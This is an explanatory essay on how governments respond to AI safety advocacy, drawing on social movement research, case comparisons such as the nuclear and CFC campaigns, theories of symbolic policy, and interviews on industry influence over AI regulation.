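# How AI safety advocacy fares once its demands reach government

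## What do AI safety advocates ask of governments, and what counts as getting it?

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort by experts, campaign groups and company staff to make governments act against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms include biological and cyber attacks that AI makes easier, and AI systems that escape their developers' control; some advocates fear human extinction. Most of the demands concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Since 2023 governments have responded with hearings, summits, company pledges, testing institutes and a few statutes. Observers disagree about how far these responses meet the advocates' demands, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success.

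### The advocates

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, describes the community as a loose set of people who share detailed and dire worries about AI. Many of them, he writes, came to it through effective altruism, a movement that began at Oxford as an attempt to apply philosophy to charitable giving and later turned to threats to humanity's long-term survival. Others are computer scientists or law professors, and some build AI models themselves.

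Academic researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio bring scientific standing to AI safety advocacy. Policy institutes, among them the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, write proposals and lobby for them. Protest groups such as PauseAI demonstrate in the street. Company employees sign letters, speak to the press or resign. Their demands vary. For example, an engineer at a frontier company may favour rules the company could accept, while PauseAI wants the company to stop training larger models.

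The AI community was organising before the present campaign began. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveys its efforts from 2013 to 2019. AI researchers helped bring autonomous weapons before the United Nations forum that had negotiated over landmines and blinding lasers, though no ban had followed when the paper was written. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Researchers also joined official bodies, including a group of 52 experts that wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission, and the British government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that members of the AI community had proposed.

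Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he was describing his own community. He chose his cases as illustrations rather than as a representative sample, so they show that such activism sometimes worked but not how often. He expected the advocates to keep their access to decision-makers, but he also expected the subject to become less novel and more partisan, which might reduce their opportunity for influence.

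Severe risk from frontier AI reached government agendas in 2023, with two open letters. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the companies did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which proposed no particular law.

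Frazier concludes that the moratorium letter drew headlines but did nothing to slow AI's momentum. Yet he opens the same article with a policy roadmap from a bipartisan group of US senators, and takes its section on safeguarding against AI risks as a sign of the advocates' political relevance. Both judgements can be right, because the advocates had an agenda win, meaning that officials publicly treated their concern as a matter needing a decision, but the companies kept training models. It is hard to say how much credit the letters deserve for the agenda win, since ChatGPT had come out only months before and politicians had noticed it without help.

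### The demands

Sorted roughly by how much each would take out of a company's hands, the main demands are these:

1. Transparency. A company must publish how it assesses severe risks and what it found. It still decides alone what to build and release.
2. Independent evaluation. Model evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Developers do this themselves; advocates want a government body or another outside party to do it too, with enough access to the model to find what the developer missed.
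3. Incident reporting. A company must tell an authority, by a deadline, when a model causes serious harm or comes close to it.
4. Liability. People whom a model harms can recover their losses from the developer. No official has to foresee the harm, but compensation is little use after a disaster that exceeds everything the company owns.
5. Power to block a model. An authority can forbid the release of a model that it judges too dangerous, or order its withdrawal.
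6. Licensing. The company needs permission before it trains or releases a model at all, so that if the authority does nothing the model stays on the shelf.
7. An agreed slowdown or halt. Governments, probably by treaty, limit or stop training above some level of capability, whatever the record of the individual company.

The order is debatable, because strict liability with large damages could constrain a company more than a blocking power that officials never use.

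Campaigns usually ask for several of these together. Besides the pause, the signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted new regulatory authorities, auditing and certification, and liability for harm from AI. If a government granted half of these demands but refused the pause, the part that made the news, it would be unclear whether the advocates had won. In *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on what social movements achieve, Giugni (1998) warns that talk of success treats a movement as a single body with one aim, when its members often disagree about what that aim is. For example, a policy institute might celebrate a transparency law that PauseAI regards as a distraction.

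Research on social movements has partly moved away from the word "success" for this reason. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that a group with far-reaching goals can fail to achieve its programme and still win substantial benefits for the people it speaks for. A group can also get what it asked for with negligible consequences. Preventing a loss also counts as a gain, as when advocates stop a government from repealing a testing rule, even though the law stays the same.

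These measurements show how far a government moved towards a demand, not whether it should have. A critic who thinks AI safety advocates already have too much influence can use the same measurements and consider a high score a bad result.

### Schumaker's five levels

The political scientist Paul Schumaker proposed a scale in 1975 for how far authorities respond to a movement's demands. It has five levels:

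- Access: officials hear the advocates.
- Agenda: officials take up the demand as something to decide.
- Policy: the government adopts a law or rule in line with the demand.
- Output: officials enforce it.
- Impact: the problem that prompted the demand shrinks.

A campaign need not achieve these in order. In 1995 Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell over its plan to destroy the Brent Spar, a disused oil rig in the North Sea. Sales fell, and Shell dropped the plan within weeks. According to Giugni, the company was worried about its sales and public image, and no new law played a part. Agencies can also extend their mandates without new legislation, as Amenta and colleagues say happened with American labour commissions and affirmative action.

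The "policy" level is also rather coarse. Amenta and colleagues separate a bill's content from its passage, which is useful for AI law because sponsors may get a bill through by removing the clauses that companies objected to. Someone who records only that the bill passed will miss this.

Whether a study finds that a movement influenced policy can depend on the measure it uses. Kolb gives an example in *Protest and Opportunities*. Burstein and Santoro both studied the civil rights movement's effect on US equal-employment policy. Burstein counted the sponsors of bills and found no influence from protest, while Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence.

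Impact is the hardest level to observe in the case of AI. A campaign for higher wages can check whether wages rose, but AI safety advocates want to lower the probability of disasters that have mostly not happened, and nobody can count the disasters a rule prevented. Observers have to rely on signs such as a company delaying a release after a bad test result, which is evidence about the company's conduct but doesn't establish whether the risk fell.

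### Gamson's two tests

Schumaker's scale measures what the authorities did. The sociologist William Gamson looked at what became of the challengers, in a study of 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. Critics attacked his statistics, but his definitions have had a long life. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, quotes them. The test of acceptance is whether a group's opponents come to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The test of new advantages is whether the people it speaks for gain what it sought, during the campaign or in its aftermath. Two tests with two answers each give four outcomes:

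| | Gains what it asked for | Does not gain it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised as legitimate | Full response | Recognition without gains (co-optation) |
| Not recognised | Gains without recognition | Collapse |

Gains without recognition would describe a government that adopts mandatory testing while it refuses to meet the people who proposed it.

Later scholars have found acceptance a less useful test of success than Gamson did. Amenta and colleagues observe that democratic states generally recognise the organisations that challenge them, so acceptance seldom distinguishes one campaign from another. It distinguishes even less among AI researchers, who, according to Belfield, had access to top decision-makers years before the 2023 letters. An invitation to the ministry is therefore weak evidence of progress for the professors and the institutes, and the main question is which of the two outcomes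 in the upper row of the table they get. Recognition would mean more for a protest group that officials regard as a nuisance.

Amenta and colleagues prefer to ask about inclusion, meaning whether challengers take up state positions through election or appointment. They caution that appointing someone who took part in the campaign is different from appointing someone who merely belongs to the group it was meant to benefit. This caution applies well to AI, since a computer scientist on an advisory board may never have supported any of the seven demands.

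There is also disagreement about whether recognition without gains, known as co-optation, is a failure. In everyday use the term is an accusation, but a 1992 study by Amenta and others, summarised by Giugni, put co-optation on the lowest of three levels of success. Giugni also cites work in which groups win substantial gains more easily once they have some acceptance. If that is right, a seat on a committee may lead to larger gains later. But the seat may instead quiet the person who takes it, letting the government keep its existing policy, and the appointment alone does not show which will happen.

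### One demand, four answers

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the remaining terms: a campaign asks its government for a law requiring every frontier AI company to test its models, before release, for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

A parliamentary committee might hear testimony from a campaign's director, with members of both parties appearing to agree, and publish a report that calls the matter urgent. On Schumaker's scale this is access, and it becomes an agenda win if ministers say that they must decide. The response is symbolic, because the government has acknowledged the demand without obliging anyone to do anything differently.

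Next the minister announces a pledge. Five companies promise to test their models, the minister appoints the director to a new board on AI testing, and the bill disappears from the timetable without announcement. If the appointment took the place of the law, this is co-optation, meaning that the challengers received a place in the process instead of what they had asked for. It is also absorption, a broader term for advocates, their organisations or their vocabulary becoming part of the official process, whether or not the demand is met. If the minister had appointed the director and also passed the law, that would have been absorption without co-optation. The same is true when a ministry starts to use the campaign's phrases in its speeches.

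A year later, after a scare, parliament passes the law, and the campaign has reached Schumaker's policy level. But the law gives the job of checking the tests to an office with no staff or budget. Two of the companies test as before, and the other three file a page of general assurances that nobody reads. This gap between an adopted policy and what people do in practice is called decoupling.

Then the treasury funds the office. It hires biologists and fines one company, and all five now run the tests. This is a substantive response, meaning a government act that changes what companies or officials must do and has money, powers or penalties behind it. The campaign has reached the output level, but decoupling can still occur later. Suppose the tests consist of exam questions about microbiology, and a model that does badly on them can still coach a patient user through the laboratory work. Every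 company complies, but the danger stays about the same. Scholars also use "decoupling" for this gap between a practice that people follow faithfully and its intended result.

### Pledges that bind and statutes that do not

It would be convenient to count every pledge as symbolic and every statute as substantive, and it would often be wrong.

A voluntary commitment is a public pledge, by a company or a government, with no legal penalty written into it. There can still be outside pressure to keep it. If the minister in the invented case had announced that the state would buy AI only from companies that sent their test results to a government laboratory, companies would have had a financial reason to keep the pledge, and it would count as substantive even without a statute. In some countries, a regulator can also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive trade practice.

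Staff can also exert pressure. Belfield attributes the successes of AI activism to a shared culture and to the scarcity of AI specialists, whom companies could not easily do without. Google's retreat from Project Maven changed what the company did, and outsiders could check it by seeing whether the contract was renewed. It is much harder to hold anyone to a promise to test "responsibly". But the retreat settled only that one case. Two months later, in August 2018, news broke of Project Dragonfly, Google's secret work on a censored search engine for China, and two employees wrote that organising against one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

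Statutes can fall short in ways other than lacking a budget. Legislators may set the threshold so high that no existing model meets it, or leave the definition of a dangerous ability to a later rule that no agency writes. Amenta and colleagues note that challengers sometimes win only a one-time symbolic benefit, designed mainly to reassure voters or other bystanders, and that lasting benefits are more likely when implementation is more secure. A statute that requires what every company already does is harder to judge. It looks empty because conduct does not change when it takes effect, but if enforced, it prevents companies from dropping their tests when a competitor gets ahead. Such a law should therefore be judged by whether companies keep testing once they have a strong reason to stop.

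Even a clear change of conduct doesn't show who caused it. Giugni does not rule out that a third party, such as a politician, persuaded Shell to back down over the Brent Spar. The five companies in the invented case might have started testing because an insurer insisted, or because their own scientists were alarmed. The campaign's demand would then have been met, but not because of the campaign.

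## How often do campaigns that reach the agenda win anything of substance?

About half of the groups in the best-known historical sample of American protest got most or all of what they asked for. A later review of research on social movements found strong or moderate political influence in about 70 per cent of its cases. Neither sample was limited to campaigns whose demands officials had already taken up, so neither figure measures exactly how often such campaigns succeed. Fewer studies follow a demand from that point, and they mostly find that protest does more to get a subject discussed than to get a law passed.

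### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson's study, the source of the two tests of success, was a critique of the pluralist view that the American political system was open to groups that organised. A fair test of that view has to include forgotten failures as well as famous successes, so Gamson drew his 53 groups at random from hundreds of candidates. According to Abigail Fuller's summary of his results, 49 per cent of the groups achieved most or all of the new advantages they sought.

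That makes 26 groups, not all of them recognised by their opponents. The other 27 include both groups that collapsed and groups that won little beyond recognition, so we can't tell from the 49 per cent how common co-optation was. Giugni regrets that Gamson defined four outcomes and then hardly used them. Most of Gamson's analysis treats acceptance and new advantages separately.

Gamson mainly wanted to find out which kinds of group did well. Successful groups tended to have a single demand, a centralised and bureaucratic organisation, and few internal splits. Groups that used violence or other disruptive tactics also did better, while groups that suffered violence did worse. Whether the times were quiet or turbulent mattered little, although political crises seemed to have some effect.

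Gamson printed his data in his book, which allowed other sociologists to reanalyze them with better statistics. In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) found that groups threatening to replace or destroy established groups usually failed, and that groups with many strong alliances tended to do better than those fighting alone. Giugni counts their paper among those that support Gamson's finding on the use of force, but Steedly and Foley write that violence did little to help predict success. Mirowsky and Ross (1981) concluded that a group's own beliefs and goals mattered more than outside support or the situation it faced. Frey and others (1992) again found that groups were more likely to fail if they had factions or aimed to displace someone else.

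Jack Goldstone reached a very different conclusion from the same data in 1980. He found that organisation and tactics had no effect on whether or when campaigns succeeded. He argued that success depended on whether the country was going through a broad national crisis. Gamson replied and others joined in, but they did not settle the dispute. If Goldstone is right, a campaign's skill matters less than whether it still exists when a crisis arrives.

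Critics also objected to the sample, a large share of which was trade unions. Morris Zelditch pointed out that one group's success may have depended on how another fared, in which case the 53 groups aren't independent trials.

The finding about displacement is the most relevant to AI safety advocacy. A transparency law leaves frontier AI companies in place, as does a licensing system whose conditions they can meet, but a halt to training threatens their business. If the pattern from 1800 to 1945 still holds, which is a large assumption, advocates of a halt are likely to fail more often than advocates of disclosure, however well they organise.

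### Fifty-four cases from the journals

Amenta and colleagues instead counted the results of other people's studies. They gathered the articles on movements' political effects that appeared between 2001 and 2009 in four leading sociology journals and in *Mobilization*, the main specialist journal. The 45 articles covered 54 cases, each a movement or a movement organisation. In 50 of the 54, the original researchers found at least one positive link between a political outcome and some measure of the movement, such as its membership or the number of its protests. In 45 cases they had also controlled for other likely causes, either statistically or by choosing which cases to compare.

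A positive link may still be a small one. Amenta and colleagues therefore graded the strength of influence, using the original researchers' judgement where there was one and their own where there was not. They classed 18 cases as strong, 20 as moderate and 12 as weak. Three showed no influence, and in one the movement's effect was negative. The grades differ a good deal between kinds of movement:

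| Movement | Cases | Strong or moderate influence | Weak, none or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black civil rights | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Feminism and women's rights | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Labour | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Environment | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Other civil rights | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Lesbian and gay | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Antiwar | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Christian Right | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nativist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other and non-US | 11 | 10 | 1 |
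| Total | 54 | 38 | 16 |

The overall 70 per cent depends heavily on civil rights and feminism, which account for 22 of the cases. These are among the largest movements in American history, and scholars study them partly because they changed so much. AI safety advocacy has more in common with the environmental and antiwar movements, which also ask governments to prevent a danger to everyone and face opposition from an industry or a military establishment. Those two movements account for only eight cases, three of them strong or moderate. That is too few to estimate a rate, but it gives no reason to expect 70 per cent.

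Amenta and colleagues list the kinds of policy that movements find hard to change, including policies with high political or material stakes and policies on military matters, where movements are more likely to face powerful opponents. Frontier AI has very high commercial stakes, and governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security.

Most of the studies are also narrow. Forty of the 54 cases concern a specific policy at a particular time, and only ten cover several laws or all the legislation on a movement's main issue. A movement can influence one vote without getting much of its programme. Journals may also be more likely to publish papers that find an effect, which would push the percentage up further.

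In 47 of the 50 cases with a positive link, its strength depended on something besides the movement. Most often this was the party in power. Sociologists call this political mediation: a campaign gets results when politicians or officials see some benefit to themselves in helping it. For a national campaign in the United States with far-reaching goals, Amenta and colleagues list five things that it is likely to need at the same time:

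- a favourable balance between the parties
- its issue already on the agenda
- strong organisation and many mobilised supporters
- claims that the public and political elites find credible
- a way to reward friends and punish opponents, usually at elections

Reaching the agenda meets one of the five conditions. Amenta and colleagues add that smaller changes, such as reaching the agenda or extending an existing policy, seem to need few of these conditions, so it is unsurprising that many campaigns get a hearing and go no further. The list also suggests a weakness in AI safety advocacy in 2023, when it had eminent signatories but no bloc of people who would vote a senator out over model evaluation.

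### From the hearing to the law

Amenta and colleagues conclude that protest influences agenda-setting more than any later stage, up to and including implementation. One of the studies they rely on, by Sarah Soule and Brayden King (2006), followed the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of equal legal rights for women in the US Constitution, through the state legislatures between 1972 and 1982. It found that the movement had the most influence early in the process. The amendment failed, three states short of the 38 it needed.

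Olzak and Soule (2009) found that environmental protest through institutional channels influenced congressional hearings in the US, but that its effect was confined to this agenda-setting phase. Hearings are associated with later action on policy, according to work by Frank Baumgartner and Christine Mahoney that the review cites, so protest may have contributed to environmental laws indirectly. An AI safety campaigner could fairly count a hearing as progress on that basis. But public alarm may cause both hearings and laws, in which case an extra hearing would not bring a law any closer.

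The evidence that movements lose influence after agenda-setting is thin, because researchers examined whether a movement's effect varied with the stage of legislation in only six of the 54 cases. They also concentrated on protest, to which politicians respond quickly if they respond at all, and paid much less attention to slower methods, such as lawsuits and years of work in elections. Amenta and colleagues therefore ask for more research on the stages beyond agenda-setting. They think the drop in influence may mean that protest has great limits as a strategy, or that the methods that attract supporters are of little help at later stages.

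The Townsend Plan, an American campaign for old-age pensions in the 1930s, had this second problem. It quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, yet it could not present coherent testimony to Congress. The leaders who recruited supporters were often at odds with its lobbyists and electoral strategists, who were relatively understaffed. To attract the elderly, it had promised generous pensions of $200 a month. When it sponsored a bill with more modest payments, opponents used the $200 figure to turn the public against the bill. Warnings of human extinction could cause AI safety advocates similar trouble if companies use them to make a modest rule on incident reporting look like the first step towards a ban.

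But the Townsend Plan also shows that a campaign can still have influence after it reaches the agenda. The legislators it endorsed significantly increased spending on old-age programmes, and senators' willingness to vote for a key pension bill depended partly on its electoral work. Kenneth Andrews found similar influence at the last stage, implementation. The civil rights movement in the American South made gains in how officials carried out policy where it had varied leaders, several organisations and money from its own members. Neither movement achieved these results through protest alone.

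Counting bills and votes also misses co-optation, in which the state admits a movement's advocates to the policy process without meeting their demand. Dorothy McBride and Amy Mazur looked for it in *The Politics of State Feminism* (2010), a cross-national study of women's movements and the government agencies set up to deal with women's issues. For each policy debate, they recorded whether the state met the movement's demand and whether it admitted the movement's advocates to the process.

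### Harrison's estimates for technologies

Most of these campaigns wanted rights or benefits for a group of people, whereas AI safety advocates want to restrain a technology. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) looked for precedents of that kind. He wrote it during a summer research project with the Existential Risk Alliance, in reply to Mustafa Suleyman's argument that general-purpose technologies always spread. Harrison thought electricity and the printing press were poor comparisons because individual tinkerers developed them and no arms race was under way. He preferred cases with powerful commercial or geopolitical interests behind the technology and a comparable motive for restraining it.

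For each case he estimated how much protest had changed the probability of the outcome. The figures in the table are his own judgements, in percentage points, made after two to five hours of research on each case. An estimate of 30–50 for the European moratorium on genetically modified crops means he thinks the moratorium would have been 30 to 50 points less likely without protest.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate |
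|---|---|
| Specific UK emissions policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
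| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison calls these ranges confidence intervals, but he did not calculate them statistically, and another reader of the same histories could reasonably choose other numbers. He says he is uncertain about the case studies and asks experts to correct them. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests and says he tried to limit how much this affected his work. He uses "protest" broadly to include public advocacy such as open letters.

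Harrison's estimates are smaller for more binding outcomes. He gives protest 20 to 40 points for the change in Reagan's position but only 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed, and less for the international rules on CFCs than for the national bans. This resembles what Soule and her co-authors found in legislatures, but it only weakly supports their finding, since Harrison may have just been more cautious about outcomes with a longer chain of causes.

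Harrison draws several lessons for AI, and the best supported is that geopolitical and commercial interests do not always win. Germany closed its last nuclear plants in April 2023 despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also argues that experts inside government benefit from public campaigns outside it. Scientists advising US departments pushed for a strong treaty on CFCs while Friends of the Earth urged consumers to boycott products that contained the gases. His cases show that restraint is possible, but it is hard to tell from them how often campaigns succeed. He was looking for technologies that governments or scientists had restrained and where protest might have played a part, so failed campaigns had little chance of entering the table.

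### Missing campaigns and uncertain credit

Selection bias affects nearly all of this research. In *Movement Emergence and Success*, the sociologist Doug McAdam describes 20 communities that faced risky energy projects. Only one of these communities produced a movement, so a researcher who studied only movements would miss the other 19. Gamson's random sample reduces the problem by including obscure groups, but he could only draw from groups that had organised and left a record. A study of AI safety would have the same problem if it began with the open letters of 2023 and ignored warnings that no newspaper printed.

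The selection can also hide successes. A campaign may be so effective that a government never proposes the policy campaigners feared, which leaves no debate to study.

Even when a campaign's demand is met, the campaign may not be the reason. The two geoengineering experiments in Harrison's table both involved spraying from balloons, and both ended after open letters, but he treats them very differently. SCoPEx, a Harvard project, planned a test flight in Sweden that would not release any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, demanded its cancellation, and about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harrison thinks the letter was probably the main reason. SPICE, a British project, announced a postponement in September 2011, and a campaign organisation published its letter against the project later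 the same day. The team had expected opposition, but its lead scientist attributed the eventual cancellation to a conflict of interest over a patent application.

Some groups gain without much campaigning. Amenta and colleagues cite John Skrentny's work on affirmative action rules at the US Department of Labor. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from the rules although the organisations representing them had made little effort to obtain them. White ethnic groups campaigned for inclusion but failed because of how policymakers perceived them. Simply counting campaigns and benefits would therefore be a poor way to work out why some groups gained and others didn't.

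According to Amenta and colleagues, a historian who wants to claim influence convincingly has to show that the campaign changed political leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, votes key to its passage, or the speed or manner of its implementation. For an AI law, this would mean comparing drafts of the bill or finding a legislator who changed sides after meeting the advocates. The law's resemblance to an earlier open letter would not be enough.

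Public opinion is the rival cause that is hardest to separate from the effect of campaigns. Kolb lists it with interest groups, the media and political parties among the forces that act on policy at the same time as movements do. If voters become worried about AI because they use it every day, politicians may act and campaigners may gain members without either causing the other. Funders of protest see public opinion as a way for protest to influence policy. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites research from the US and Europe in which greater public concern made environmental policies more likely, and infers that protests which raise concern also affect policy. The inference is sound if the protests caused the concern. Checking whether they did requires opinion surveys from before and after the protests, and some way to allow for whatever else was in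 the news.

A gain may also be short-lived. According to Giugni, Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argue that governments expand welfare during unrest and usually withdraw the concessions once it subsides. Whether a researcher judges such a campaign a success therefore depends on when they check. Many AI policies are only two or three years old, so a count made now may include some that governments will later repeal or stop enforcing.

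It is also doubtful how much of this evidence applies to AI safety advocates. Amenta and colleagues define a political movement as one that mobilises ordinary citizens to correct a lack of power. They exclude professional bodies such as the American Medical Association, whose members already have a voice in politics. This definition covers PauseAI but not the prize-winning computer scientists and company directors who sign a letter. Such people get meetings easily but may have little to threaten a politician with if the meeting leads nowhere.

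Few of the opponents in these studies resemble frontier AI companies either. Harvard could drop an experiment without losing much, and Harrison suspects universities are more sensitive to public pressure than corporations with large investments to protect. He suggests the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when, in his view, universities dominated the research. The chemical company DuPont was a more formidable opponent, but by the mid-1980s it supported an international agreement to cut CFCs and expected to profit from substitutes. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier AI models.

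He took some comfort in how small the AI companies were. In October 2023 he put OpenAI's value at about $30 billion, far below that of the major oil companies, and expected AI firms to be spending less on lobbying than the fossil fuel industry. The comparison no longer held by March 2026, when *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026) put the company's value at $852 billion. None of the comparative studies includes an opponent that grew nearly this fast while legislators were still deciding what to do about it. A five-year delay can also undermine an AI rule more than a pension bill, because by the time the rule passes it may apply to models that companies no longer build.

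## Why do governments answer demands with symbols, and when do symbols later bind?

A government that has taken up a demand can pass a law, drop the matter, or make a symbolic gesture that obliges nobody to change. Researchers suggest that such gestures may calm the public, buy time, or result from rules so vague that companies decide for themselves what compliance means. Governments may also respond this way because the demand serves none of the state's existing purposes. Studies of AI policy add industry influence as an explanation. A more innocent possibility is that officials don't yet know what rule to write. Symbolic gestures sometimes matter later, because advocates can hold governments and companies to promises that nobody meant seriously. The best statistical evidence, which comes from human rights treaties, is that signing does little by itself and that outside pressure does more.

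### Calming a worried public

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, the political scientist Murray Edelman (1960) tried to explain why the public goes quiet about the regulation of business. He studied quiescence, meaning that people stop making demands, because researchers cannot observe apathy, the state of mind that other scholars often blamed. He distinguished an interest in resources, such as money or freedom to act, from an interest in symbols suggesting that someone has a threat under control.

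Edelman argued that a large, unorganised public often settles for symbols. When a law with a stirring title passes, people assume that somebody is dealing with the problem, while the affected companies keep studying the law's details and protecting their interests. His 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, extended the argument to politics in general. It plausibly applies to AI, since most people who worry about the technology do not belong to any organisation that reads draft legislation.

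If Edelman is right, public pressure should fall after a symbolic gesture, while budgets and company conduct stay the same. Heavy company spending to defeat a measure would be evidence against him, because companies have little reason to fight a mere symbol. His idea is also easy to apply too early. Econlib's blog post *a must read* (December 2010) described Elizabeth Warren as a source of what Edelman called symbolic reassurance. She was then setting up the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which in 2016 fined the bank Wells Fargo $100 million over accounts its staff opened without customers' permission.

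Campaigners themselves can also fall quiet. In *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance* (1975), Edelman argued that low-status groups become quiet when their dealings with the authorities are presented as joint participation in policymaking. Eminent AI researchers are not a low-status group, but a protest organisation that accepts an invitation to a "stakeholder dialogue" may find it harder to tell its supporters that it is in a fight.

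### Buying time

Murray Edelman's explanation does not require anyone to plan a deception, but Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross, in *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), examined officials and interest groups that deliberately try to keep a demand off the agenda. They begin with whatever takes the least effort, which usually means ignoring the problem or denying that it exists. If the demand survives, they attack the campaigners' credibility or try to placate them. They may appoint a committee, take one step for show, borrow the campaign's language, or claim that they lack the power to act.

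AI safety advocates had already reached the agenda in 2023, so Cobb and Ross were writing about an earlier stage. But a committee can delay a bill as easily as a discussion. A minister who honestly wants to learn will also appoint a committee, so its timing and instructions are better evidence of the minister's motive than its existence. Deflection is the more likely explanation if ministers appoint the committee just as a bill gains support, set no date for its report, and ignore the report when it arrives. Deflection is less likely if the committee reports on time and its recommendations go into a bill.

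### Leaving compliance to the companies

A law can have symbolic results even when its sponsors wanted real ones. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination in employment but said little about what employers had to do to comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, uses a survey of 346 organisations to trace their responses. Many created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. Regulators and courts could see these structures, but an employer could have them and still hire much as before. A personnel manager might sincerely believe that the new office was what the law required.

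A law that required frontier AI companies to take "reasonable" steps against catastrophic risk could produce the same pattern. The companies would appoint safety officers and write risk frameworks, and a regulator without a standard of its own might start to judge them by those frameworks. Lauren Edelman's explanation would look weaker if precise laws produced equally symbolic offices. She also allowed for a better outcome, in which the new offices create a constituency inside the organisation that presses for the law's aims. A company's safety team might play that role, provided it has some power over releases.

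In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell expected the spread of auditing to change the form that decoupling usually takes. Auditors make it harder for an organisation to ignore its own policy, so they expected gaps between a practice and its intended result to become more common than gaps between policy and practice. AI safety advocates who ask for independent model evaluation could therefore get evaluations that are carried out but do little to reduce harm. This would be less of a concern if test results turned out to predict which models cause harm in use.

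### Demands that serve the state's own purposes

John Dryzek and colleagues compared environmental movements in the United States, Britain, Germany and Norway in *Green States and Social Movements* (2003). They argued that every modern state has tasks it cannot neglect, such as keeping order, competing with other states and sustaining economic growth. Environmentalists who entered the official process made large gains when they could link their demand to one of these tasks. Otherwise they tended to get access and modest concessions. Norway gave environmental groups money and committee seats, which left few independent organisations to press for more.

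This explanation separates the demands of AI safety advocates more sharply than the others do. Testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons fits a task that every government already has. A halt to training conflicts with growth and, unless rivals halt too, with security. Under this explanation, governments would refuse the halt but fund the testing and describe it as security work. The British government made this change in description when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

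The argument's weakness is that security can support opposite policies. An official who fears that China will build better AI may cite national security as a reason to leave companies alone. Unless the researcher says in advance which policy the state's needs favour, any outcome will seem to fit the argument. A stronger test would be a demand with no plausible link to security, growth or order. If a government imposed costly AI rules purely to protect, say, artists or minority groups, that would be some evidence against the argument Dryzek and his colleagues make.

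### Industry influence, in interviews and in the news

Companies may contribute to all of this by asking for the vague wording, suggesting the committee, or supplying the argument about China. Critics call the result regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when a policy goes against the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it. This definition excludes bad policies that no company sought and lobbying that produces good policy.

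In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with experts in government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
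|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Frame the problem and the possible solutions |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers who may influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts or release only favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to experts and famous executives |
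| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists or pay for coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money or favours to politicians |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Stall official or standard-setting work |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more material than they can assess |
| Private threats | 0 | Threaten lawsuits or bad publicity |

Agenda-setting includes voluntary commitments as well as the argument that regulation would make the United States lose an AI arms race with China. Some interviewees worried that companies' safety policies and their 2023 White House pledges were setting the terms for later regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because this would cost them little and force competitors to match them. Voluntary pledges can therefore become binding without changing what the companies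 that made them do.

The counts show how many interviews named a channel as important, not how much policy it changed. Interviewees had a list in front of them, which may have led them to name things they would not have raised themselves. The figures also date from early 2024. Donations came up in only four interviews, but a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since pledged tens of millions of dollars.

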